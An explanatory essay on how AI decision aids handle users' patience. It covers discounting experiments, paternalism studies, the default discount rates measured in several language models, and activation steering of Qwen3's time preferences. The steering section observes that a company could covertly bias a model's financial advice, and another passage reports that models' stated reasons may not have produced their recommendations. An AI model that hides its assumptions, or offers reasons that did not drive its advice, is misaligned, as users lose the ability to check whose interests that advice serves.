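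Lawyers interpret a fiduciary's loyalty in two ways. On the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the client's directions, while the best-interests model allows more discretion in serving the client. Benthall and Shekman favour the second for AI systems because users' instructions are always incomplete. For example, an email provider may briefly keep deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident.

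Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary could help clients by correcting inconsistencies in how they discount the future. An AI system might infer what a client finds rewarding by assuming one level of patience, then advise her using the same rewards but greater patience. However, Skalse and Abate prove that choices alone generally leave the rewards too uncertain for this. Benthall and Shekman also report Julia Puaschunder's argument that a fiduciary handling people's data may have a duty to correct their inconsistencies, and even to be more patient than they are.

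An aid that is more patient than its client goes beyond correcting her by her own aims. The second user never reverses her plans and may be content with how she discounts, so adding patience to her weights would overrule her. One could still argue that the aid serves her best interests, but a duty to serve them doesn't determine what they are. The law sometimes fills this gap with a fixed standard. Under the American prudent investor rule, trustees serve a beneficiary's interests by following modern portfolio theory, and they need not avoid companies whose politics she dislikes. A similar rule for patience would have to specify how much a 30-year-old should care about being 70, which is the point in dispute.

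The duty is more useful for protecting the user from whoever runs the aid. A savings company that earns fees on deposits makes more money when its customers are patient, and a lender makes more when they are impatient. Under a duty of loyalty, neither could choose a discount factor for its own benefit. Under a duty of care, the aid would have to check whether the user is short of cash before treating her impatience as a bias. Benthall and Shekman also mention a duty of disclosure, under which fiduciaries must reveal facts that matter to the client. An aid that recommends waiting for the 130 units would then have to tell the first user that it has given next year more weight than she does. It is still unsettled whether such duties legally apply to AI systems, but a designer can follow them anyway.

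## How much measured impatience is error

An aid that copies the user's patience and an aid that corrects it both start from a discount function fitted to her choices. But those choices also depend on how well she calculates. To decide what $50 in a year is worth today, she has to combine the amount, the delay and her sense of how much the delay matters, and she may do this badly. An aid that copies her answers would then repeat her miscalculations, and one that sets β to 1 might correct for a present bias she never had.

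### Payments that shrink instead of waiting

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave 500 people the same kind of problem with and without a delay, to separate miscalculation from impatience. Participants used choice lists to value hypothetical delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They also valued "shrunk" payments, such as $50 reduced by 4 percent 12 times in a row, which they would receive immediately. Each reduction stood in for a month of delay.

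A shrunk payment has a single correct value, but a delayed payment does not, because people may differ in patience. Shrinking $50 by 4% 12 times leaves 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31. Shrinking it 84 times, to match a delay of seven years, leaves about $1.60. Participants had a one-in-five chance of a real bonus, which could depend on their answers about shrunk payments, so mistakes could cost them money.

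On average, people valued shrunk payments too low after a few steps and too high after many. With delays, the annual discount implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. With shrinking, the equivalent discount fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps. The hyperbolic pattern was therefore 86 percent as strong when nobody had to wait. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ form to the shrunk payments, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 a step but also got a β of 0.85. Such a β would normally count as clear evidence of present bias, but every payment was immediate.

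People who put a low value on shrunk payments also tended to put a low value on delayed payments, with a correlation of 0.34. That is high for research on time preference, but it accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in answers. So a designer couldn't use one person's mistakes about shrunk payments to estimate the error in her answers about delayed ones.

### How miscalculation produces a hyperbolic curve

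In an earlier working paper, which *Complexity and Time* replaced, Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, explain the pattern by a pull towards the middle. Someone who finds a valuation difficult gives an answer somewhere between her true value and a default that ignores the delay:

Answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is lower when a person is less sure of herself. In the experiments, the best-fitting default was always about half of the later payment.

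Suppose a user has a steady δ of 0.93 a year and no present bias, and λ is 0.8. When she says what $100 at various delays is worth to her today, each answer is 80 percent her true value and 20 percent a default of $50.

| Delay | True value to her | Her answer | Yearly rate implied by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $93 | $84 | 18.5% |
| 2 years | $86 | $79 | 12.4% |
| 5 years | $70 | $66 | 8.8% |
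| 10 years | $48 | $49 | 7.5% |
| 30 years | $11 | $19 | 5.7% |

Her true rate is 7.5 percent throughout, but her answers look hyperbolic. If an aid fitted the β–δ form to the first two rows, it would get a β of 0.90 and report a present bias that she doesn't have. The error also makes her look more patient than she is at long delays. An aid that copied her answers would give too little weight to benefits next year and too much to a pension 30 years away.

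### Doubtful and inconsistent answers

If the hyperbolic pattern comes from miscalculation, it should be strongest among people who are unsure of their answers. Enke and colleagues tested this with 645 people who made hypothetical choices about money and 500 who chose between real food delivery vouchers. Each voucher was valid for only a week, so people couldn't save it for later.

After each list, participants said how likely their true valuation was to lie in the range they had just given. Enke and colleagues call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. Participants had some doubt in 75 percent of their answers on money and 83 percent of those on vouchers. When the same list came up twice, they gave a different answer 60 percent of the time.

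When people expressed doubt about their answers, the yearly discount those answers implied was 4.5 times as high for a one-month delay as for a seven-year delay, but it was only twice as high when they were certain. Among answers that were both certain and consistent, the discount fell a tenth as steeply with delay as among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure is less secure than the result with shrunk payments, because people who express doubt may differ from confident ones in other ways, including how they really feel about waiting.

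Another experiment avoided this problem by making the task harder. For 302 people, Enke and colleagues wrote either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic problems, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds per list. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 percent, and the hyperbolic pattern became stronger. The time limit doesn't explain this result, since Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when the comparison group also had 25 seconds.

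People may still have a time preference. The results concern the shape of discounting in choices about money and vouchers, and even the confident participants discounted later payments. Enke and Graeber's estimates give a rough idea of how much discounting remains after allowing for doubt. For the choices about money, they estimated a β of 0.77 and a δ of 0.98 a month without that allowance, and a β of 0.86 and about the same δ with it. The weight on a payment a year away therefore rose from roughly 0.60 to 0.67. Most of the discounting over the first year remained, though in choices about money some of it may reflect interest rates or a shortage of cash.

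### What a front-end delay can and can't fix

A designer can still test for present bias by adding a front-end delay, which postpones both payments, as in the first user's second choice list. The wait between payments is the same in both lists, so a tendency to treat short and long delays too much alike should affect both answers equally. If she is more patient in the second list, the immediate payment in the first is probably the reason.

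The experiments support this reasoning. Postponing both payments by four or six months lowered the implied yearly discount by 3 to 4 percentage points in the choices about money and vouchers. In the equivalent test with shrunk payments, postponement raised the discount by about 4 points, so miscalculation may hide some present bias. The effect of postponement was unrelated to people's doubts and was no larger for harder problems. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend front-end delays for estimating present bias, and warn against inferring it from the shape of the curve.

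These effects are much smaller than the effect for the first user, whose yearly discount fell from about 30 percent to 7 percent. Perhaps few real users have a present bias that large, at least for money, though some could even if the average is small.

But a front-end delay doesn't correct the overall level of impatience. The user in the table values $100 at $84 for any one-year wait, whether it starts today or next year. A designer who compared the two answers would correctly find no present bias, but would put the user's yearly discount at 16 percent instead of 7. The experiments suggest this happens in practice, since each extra 10 points of doubt in the front-end delay tests went with a yearly discount about 4 points higher.

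An aid should therefore ask about several lengths of delay, repeat some questions and ask how sure the user is. It can also do the arithmetic for her, although Senecal and colleagues found that showing people their implied interest rates had no significant effect. If her answers remain unstable, the aid should use a range of discount rates. If she can borrow and save freely, it can compare payments using the interest rate and doesn't need to measure her patience.

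### Do doubt and shrunk payments reveal mistakes?

Economists disagree about whether these methods can identify mistakes, and most of the dispute concerns choices about risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and asked some of them why they lacked confidence in a choice. Only 38 percent of the main reasons they gave about risky choices implied that they thought they could have chosen better. Many were unsure only because they couldn't know how a lottery would turn out.

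Bernheim and colleagues also compared lotteries with similar-looking riskless tasks that had correct answers. People chose the safe option in 76 percent of the main lottery tasks. They chose its counterpart in 64 percent of the riskless tasks, although it was the best option in only half of them. When participants had to describe the options before choosing, the figures were 74 and 55 percent. Much of the apparent similarity in choices came from people who had mistaken the riskless tasks for lotteries.

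Oprea's own study of risk, which compared lotteries with riskless versions of them, has led to a similar argument. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, found that the match between the two tasks came from the 75 percent of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the remaining participants show the same pattern when their answers are measured by the mean instead of the median.

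The experiment on delays is less open to this objection. Its main comparison used only the task that each person did first, and people who started with shrunk payments didn't know that questions about delays would follow, so they had little reason to mistake shrinking for waiting. Some may still have misunderstood the instructions, and people who misunderstood "shrunk 12 times" wouldn't necessarily misunderstand "in 12 months".

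Replying to Bernheim and colleagues in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) accept that doubt alone doesn't prove a mistake. Their case about delays rests on four results together: the doubts, the inconsistent answers, the shrunk payments and the effect of harder problems. They also suggest a middle position, in which people have imperfect information about their own preferences. Someone who doesn't know exactly how patient she is may sensibly give a cautious, middling answer. On this view, an aid still shouldn't treat the curve fitted to her answers as a preference to copy, but it also can't assume that a precise discount rate lies underneath the curve.

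*Why wait?* (2026), which models choices over time in economics, biology and machine learning, raises a different challenge. It argues that hyperbolic discounting and the impatience of poor people can be rational responses to how rewards grow and what might go wrong during the wait. That may well be true of many choices outside the laboratory. It can't directly explain the results with shrunk payments, which involved no waiting, although people might have applied a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

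### Doubt and advice

People who doubt their choices may also be more willing to change them. Enke and Graeber asked 153 people to choose between food vouchers available today and vouchers available between one week and two months later. They then gave participants unexpected advice from academic economists to choose the later voucher every time. They told participants that the right choice depended on their own preferences, and neither encouraged nor discouraged following the advice.

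About 34 percent revised their choices, nearly all towards more patience. Those who had expressed doubt were 16 percentage points more likely to revise than the others, a relative increase of 80 percent. Some participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that would explain the difference only if doubtful people were more eager to please.

This supports asking users how sure they are, since a doubtful user may want help where a confident one does not, but it doesn't show that the revised choices were better. The economists knew nothing about the individual participants, and they gave advice even on the row where both vouchers were worth the same. Doubtful users may follow bad advice as readily as good advice, so an aid should ask what they are unsure about before recommending anything. If a user can't work out what the delay costs her, the aid can calculate it, but if she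 doesn't know how much she will want the money next year, the aid has to help her predict that.

### A patient person with poor forecasts

Poor forecasts can make even a perfectly patient person look impatient. In the model that Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, propose, she cares about every date equally but can't see exactly how much a future benefit will be worth to her. She imagines it and gets a noisy estimate:

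s = u + ε

Here u is the true value, s is her estimate and ε is an error that averages zero. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, so it is σ²t, where σ² is the variance for a delay of one year. Her prior, which is what she expects of benefits of this kind before thinking about this one, has mean μ and variance v.

A sensible forecaster combines the two sources and gives each a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. The share of the weight that goes to her own estimate is

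D(t) = (1/σ²t) / (1/σ²t + 1/v) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v

Her final forecast is μ + D(t)(s − μ). If the prior mean μ is zero, this is D(t) times s, which on average equals D(t) times the true value because her errors average out. An observer who knew the true values would think she was discounting hyperbolically, when she is only correcting for the unreliability of her own forecasts.

With an α of 0.434 a year, her weight on next year is 0.70, as in the hyperbolic column of the opening table. On average she would forecast a benefit of 130 units next year as about 91, so she would take 100 units now instead. She would have been better off waiting, even though nothing is wrong with her patience or her reasoning.

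The result depends on her prior being close to zero. If she expected benefits of this kind to be worth 120 units, she would forecast the 130-unit benefit at about 127 and wait. Gabaix and Laibson defend a prior of zero on the grounds that good and bad events are both common, and that even a pleasant option can have no net value once a person counts what she gives up for it. This prior is plausible for an invitation to an unfamiliar event, but less so for something she knows she enjoys.

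Their example is a driver who sees a distant pothole. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 units and hitting the hole a loss of 4, but most potholes cause a loss of only 1 and she can't see this one clearly. If the variance of her error is nine times that of the prior, she gives her own estimate a weight of one tenth. On average she expects a loss of 1.3, so she drives on. Her choice doesn't show that she is indifferent to what happens to her car a few seconds later.

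Just as a passenger with binoculars shouldn't copy her estimate, an aid that forecasts better than its user shouldn't copy her discounting. If the variance of the aid's errors were a tenth of hers, its weight on next year would be 0.96. It would value the 130 units at about 125 and advise her to wait. Multiplying its forecast by her 0.70 would overcorrect, because that weight is suited to her larger errors.

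But the aid may forecast some things worse than she does, such as how much she would enjoy a quiet retirement, even if it forecasts pension growth far better. For each kind of outcome, it should adjust its forecast to allow for its own accuracy, moving it towards what is typical for people like her instead of automatically towards zero.

Some evidence fits the idea that better forecasts make people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people who had an hour to think before dividing work between dates chose more patiently. In another study, older workers learned how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later, and the share working a year later was 4 percentage points higher.

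Enke and Graeber's results fit the model less well. The model predicts that noisy thinking should produce front-end delay effects, but they found no link between those effects and people's doubts. It also can't explain why people discount more over two six-month waits, taken one at a time, than over a single year. But the model may still be useful for decisions like choosing a career or a treatment, which involve more forecasting than valuing a sum of money.

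### Whether to offer a commitment

A patient person with poor forecasts will sometimes reverse her plans. Suppose she can have 100 units in five years or 130 in six. With an α of 0.434, she forecasts them at about 32 and 36 on average, so she plans to wait for the 130. Five years later, she can have the 100 immediately and forecasts the 130, still a year away, at about 91, so she takes the 100.

She still wouldn't want to bind herself to the original plan. In five years she will see exactly what the earlier benefit is worth and have a better forecast of the later one, which might be worth only 90. A commitment would stop her from using that knowledge. An aid that already knows the true values can tell her, and she will wait without a deposit to hold her to it.

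A present-biased user, by contrast, may abandon a plan without learning anything new. But if she is naive about her bias, she won't want a commitment either, so refusing one doesn't show which kind of user she is. Work may be a better test than money. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work started. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Experiments that carry out only a randomly selected choice, as the one with food vouchers did, may therefore underestimate it.

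When a user wants to drop a plan, the aid can ask what has changed. If she has learned, for example, that the course is poor, she should be free to reconsider. If the only change is that the work starts today, there is good reason for the aid to suggest a deposit next time.

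## Whose patience human advisers and language models recommend

A user will usually still discount the future somewhat after a decision aid has allowed for miscalculation and poor forecasts. The aid has to treat this remaining discounting as acceptable or excessive, and the standard could be her own aims or the ideals of its builders. Experiments on people who control other people's choices suggest that advisers rely heavily on their own ideals. Language models also apply default discount rates, which a user can't see in the advice.

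### Removing other people's impatient options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people in Cologne control over what somebody else could choose. Each of these "choice architects" saw menus of three options, and each option combined a payment that day with another six months later. One menu offered:

- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
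- €4 today and €2 in six months

The architect decided which options to offer a later participant, the chooser, and had to offer at least one. Taking more money early always meant getting less in total.

The design ruled out several innocent reasons for removing an option. Architects could express an opinion without removing anything, by marking an option as inadvisable or writing the chooser a message. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that was, so removing an option couldn't spare the chooser any effort or temptation. Removing an option also didn't affect the architect's pay.

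Architects still removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the middle option and 5 percent for the most patient. Each extra euro an option cost the chooser in total made architects about 3 percentage points more likely to remove it. In 65 percent of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser.

About 38 percent of architects never removed any options and left the decision to the chooser. They still advised against impatient options, in much the same pattern as the other architects did. One architect's message read "Patience is a virtue".

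To test whether some people simply enjoy interfering, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the later payment with an immediate one in an experimental currency, whose value in euros only the chooser knew. Architects therefore had no reason to object to how the chooser weighed the two payments. They restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 12 percent of these rounds, compared with 26 percent when the payments had different dates.

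### Present bias or impatience in general?

If architects were protecting choosers from present bias, they should have interfered less when no payment was immediate. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels tested this by delaying every payment in one menu by a week. With the delay, the architects chose a little more patiently for themselves, taking €0.31 less early money on average, and they expected choosers to become more patient too. But they didn't relax their restrictions, and the largest early payment they allowed fell by €0.10, a difference small enough to be chance.

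The architects therefore went beyond correcting for present bias, which is all the long-run criterion requires, and seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. People with that attitude would object to the second user in the opening example, who discounts steeply but at a constant rate, as readily as to the first.

The architects did take some account of what choosers wanted. In another part of the experiment, choosers described themselves as patient or impatient, and as happy with this or often regretting their decisions. Architects allowed impatient choosers with regrets €0.31 less early money than impatient choosers who were happy. That fits the view that an adviser should correct people's choices only to serve their own aims. But the architects also restricted the impatient choosers who were happy, which is harder to justify on that view.

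### Projecting mistakes or ideals

An architect who knows little about the chooser has to fill the gap somehow, and the obvious source is her own experience. Ambuehl and colleagues separate two ways of using it by treating any choice as an ideal minus a mistake:

c = u − m

Here c is how patiently a person chooses, u is how patiently she would ideally choose, and m is how far c falls short of u. A choice architect who projects her mistakes assumes that other people give in to temptation as she does, so she restricts their choices to protect them. One who projects her ideals assumes that others share her standard or should share it.

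These motives predict opposite results if people who choose more patiently also tend to have more patient ideals and make smaller mistakes. If architects project their own mistakes onto others, the impatient ones would set the strictest limits, because they have the most experience of giving in, whereas the patient ones would set the strictest limits if architects project their ideals.

The researchers measured each architect's own patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session, using a different kind of question so that architects couldn't easily match their answers. Among architects who ever restricted a menu, the most patient allowed about €1 less early money than the least patient, out of a largest possible difference of €5. When architects had to pick a single option for the chooser, the gap was about €1.60. An architect's own patience predicted what she imposed when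 she interfered, but not whether she interfered.

Financial knowledge could explain part of this. A chooser who takes €4 today and €2 in six months, instead of €15 in six months, gives up €13 later to have €4 now. Anyone who can borrow on ordinary terms would do better to wait. The survey by Senecal and colleagues suggests that patient people may be more likely to know this. An architect who removed the €4 option for this reason would be following Fisher's rule, not a personal ideal. But the architects showed a similar pattern where no interest rate was involved. Those who smoked or often drank heavily were less likely to support higher taxes on tobacco or alcohol in neighbouring Switzerland.

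Architects also overestimated how closely other people resembled them. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more early money than the most patient architects did. Patient architects therefore removed options that they thought few people wanted, and 30 percent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how other people had chosen didn't reduce the bias.

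A designer who sets an aid's patience by what seems reasonable to her is in much the same position. She will probably choose a level near her own ideal and believe most users agree with it. The evidence comes mainly from German students dealing with small sums, and professionals may be more careful. But Ambuehl and colleagues cite research in which financial advisers steered clients towards the same investments the advisers chose for themselves.

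### What should you choose?

People also think they should choose more patiently than they do. Białaszek, Ostaszewski and Zielonka (2018), in *A Discrepancy Between “What Should You Choose?” and “What Do You Choose?”*, gave 121 people from a Polish student pool imaginary choices between money now and more money later. One group answered "What do you choose?" and another "What should you choose?". The later payment was either 150 zlotys (about €36) or 8,000 zlotys (about €1,900), at delays from one month to ten years.

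The group that answered the "should" question discounted the large payment significantly less, but there was no reliable difference for the small one. In a parallel experiment on risky choices, the wording made no difference for either amount, so the word "should" doesn't seem to make people more cautious about everything. Many people apparently believe that waiting for a large sum is the right thing to do, but have no such belief about taking risks.

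This matters to a decision aid because users often ask what they should choose. But a person's answer to that question may not reflect her own considered aims, because she may be thinking of what a parent or a bank manager would approve of. Białaszek and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people chose more patiently when they took an expert's perspective, and another in which they chose less patiently when they took a peer's. An aid could ask the user both what she would choose and what she should choose, and then ask why her answers differ.

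### The rates that language models apply

A language model that recommends an earlier or a later payment also applies a discount rate, even if no one chose that rate deliberately. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured the rates of 16 models. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger amount later, asked it to explain its choice, and gave it no other information about the user. The delays were one month, six months, one year and five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

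They calculated three scores:

- **Implied interest rate:** the yearly rate that best fits the model's choices. If a model takes the $100 when the alternative is less than about $105 in a year, and waits when it is more, its rate is about 5 percent.
- **Reliability:** how closely the choices fit that rate. A model scores 1 if it always switches at exactly the same point, and less if its choices are mixed.
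- **Competency:** how often the model chooses correctly when the prompt states the interest rate that the user wants it to follow. The researchers tried rates from 1 to 20 percent and used amounts close to the break-even point.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
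| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
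| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
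| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

Most of these rates look more like market interest rates than human discount rates. All 16 models' one-year rates imply that the first user should wait for the $130, although her own weights favour the $100. That is good advice if she has savings or can borrow cheaply, but the same rates are too low for someone with expensive card debt.

The differences between models can also change the advice. If the later payment were $108 in a year, 14 of the models would recommend waiting, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would recommend taking the $100. If the wait were five years, the later payment would have to be about $121 to match the $100 at GPT-5 mini's rate, about $155 at Gemini 3 Pro Preview's and over $180 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

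Many models had their highest discount rate at a delay of one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the trouble of arranging a later payment. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the cash, the later payment might never arrive, and $5 might not be worth the trouble. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on guesses about the user's circumstances, and a decision aid could include questions about them.

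The researchers also tested six of the models with 36 different names for the user. (The paper gives the delay in this test as one month in one place and one year in another.) The names had no significant effect overall, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in implied rates. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview responded differently to men's and women's names. So each model's rate is fairly stable, at least for this question. But a name is a very small change to a prompt, and this test doesn't show how a model would respond to a user who mentioned a debt or an illness.

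The models could apply a user's rate if somebody supplied it, so their defaults do not come from an inability to use other rates. Fish and colleagues tested competency in every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all 15 tested models chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time.

These models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The rates reported here are a poor guide to the newer models, because rates moved in both directions between earlier versions. The rate rose from 5.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

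### Telling a model to think about the future

A designer might try to set a model's patience with a simple instruction. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models that they needed to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". They then gave the models lists of choices between small payments at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and calculated a discount factor from the answers.

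The discount factors under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that. The other ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, Grok-3, DeepSeek-chat, two Llama 3.1 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models) shifted much less, and GPT-4o even chose less patiently when told to be future-oriented.

All 12 models are now old, and the format may have made some of them look worse than they were. The prompt told them to return only the number of the question at which they would switch to the later payment, which probably hurt the models that reason in the visible answer. When Fish and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-4o a specific interest rate and asked it to explain its choice, it was right 98 percent of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a designer would be wise to let a model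 work through the calculation and to give it a specific rate, since "future-oriented" could mean almost any rate.

### Changing a model's patience from inside

Researchers can also change a model's patience without giving it instructions. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) worked with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They collected pairs of short-term and long-term answers to the same question. One pair about planning a project contrasted "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" with "What position we want in 10 years". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones. The difference is a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model wrote a reply.

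None of the answers used to find this direction came from the later test on money. In that test, the prompt described a choice between one sum now and another after a delay, and included the question "What should I choose?". The delayed sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years.

| Steering | Average multiple needed before the model recommends waiting | Share of answers recommending the later payment |
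|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was greatest at long delays. For a payment ten years away, steering towards the short term made the model require more than 56 times as much as steering towards the long term did. Steering in random directions at the same strength had smaller effects, which didn't consistently favour either payment.

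The results in the table come from very strong steering, which may have changed more than patience. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the steering direction may include those qualities. Mráz and Shenk tested one model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and they didn't check whether telling it to think long-term would work as well. Still, the experiment shows that a company could make its model's financial advice much more or less patient without leaving any trace in the conversation, and a lender would have an obvious motive to do so.

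Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for where such preferences arise in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model processes text in successive stages called layers, and several methods pointed to the middle and upper ones. The activations there for different time horizons fell roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. At the markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this graded information turned into a clear leaning towards the sooner or the later option. The leaning therefore seems to be in place before the model writes its reasons, so a user can't assume that those reasons produced the recommendation.

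Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a standard questionnaire about money and found that they discounted at between an eighth and a third of the human rate, which was a hyperbolic k of about 0.013 a day. Even at an eighth of that rate, a payment a year away would have to be nearly 60 percent larger than an immediate one to be worth waiting for. That is far above the rates in EconEvals. The two studies used different models and questions, but the gap is a good reason to measure a model's patience on the kind of decision it will advise on.

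A patient model can still recommend a payment that arrives too late. In another test, researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for someone with a stated deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger payment about half the time, depending mostly on which option was presented first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, although the smaller Claude models seemed to use a shortcut that failed at longer horizons. The test includes GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in EconEvals, but it measures only whether a model's choice meets a deadline, not what discount rate the model applies. For a user who needs money for tuition in three years, the deadline matters more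 than the discount rate.

### One default for many users

Fish and colleagues warn that a model may fall back on its own tendencies when a user doesn't state her preferences fully. They think this is especially risky if she assumes that the model's choices already reflect what she wants, and they cite an experiment by Kevin He and colleagues as evidence that people make this assumption.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model whether to take $100 now or $108 in a year. 600 of them have savings that earn 4 percent and should wait, while the other 400 have card debt at 22 percent and should take the $100 to pay down that debt. A model with GPT-5's one-year rate of 4.7 percent would recommend waiting to everyone, which is wrong for the 400 with debt. A model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate of 12 percent would recommend taking the $100, which is wrong for the 600 with savings. No single rate gives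 the right recommendation to both groups, but the answer to one question about savings and debt would be enough to advise each person correctly.

Human advisers also impose their own standards, as the Cologne experiment suggests, but those standards vary between advisers, so someone who distrusts one can ask another. A model used by millions gives them all much the same default, and a new version can change the advice to everyone at once. The user is unlikely to notice, because "wait for the $108" looks the same whether it comes from her aims or from an unstated rate. The aid could tell her that it assumed she could earn about 5 percent elsewhere, and ask whether that is right.

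An adviser's reasons won't necessarily reveal the problem, especially if they appeal to things she cares about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then asked them to compare three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

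When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40 percent of their choices went to the one that matched only their reasons, and about 30 percent went to each of the others. That preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, with no adviser consistently the favourite. Participants also became more reluctant to use any adviser as its control increased. They rejected all three in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf.

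The study was about conflicting values rather than patience, and it recorded which advisers people said they would use, not whether they followed the advice. Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with a recommendation the researchers counted as against their values. Still, the results suggest that people will welcome an adviser that disagrees with them if it appeals to what they care about.

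That could help a user who needs to hear an unwelcome recommendation, but it could also make her too trusting. An aid might tell her to save more because she wants to retire at 65, but calculate the amount using a discount rate that came from the model rather than from her. She could check this if the aid showed her the rate and the amounts it would recommend at higher and lower rates.

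## What past choices can reveal about a user's values

To show a user what it would recommend at higher and lower discount rates, an aid needs some measure of how much she values the outcomes. Such a measure is easy to get for sums of money but hard for a healthy year or a free afternoon. A designer could try to infer her values from her past behaviour and then have the aid apply them with a different discount function, but very different values can lead to the same behaviour.

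### Working backwards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act so as to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from someone's actions and inferring the rewards she was pursuing. As Skalse and Abate explain, this requires a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with given rewards would act. The most common rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

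Probability of an action ∝ exp(c × value of the action)

The higher the constant c, the more reliably the person picks the better option.

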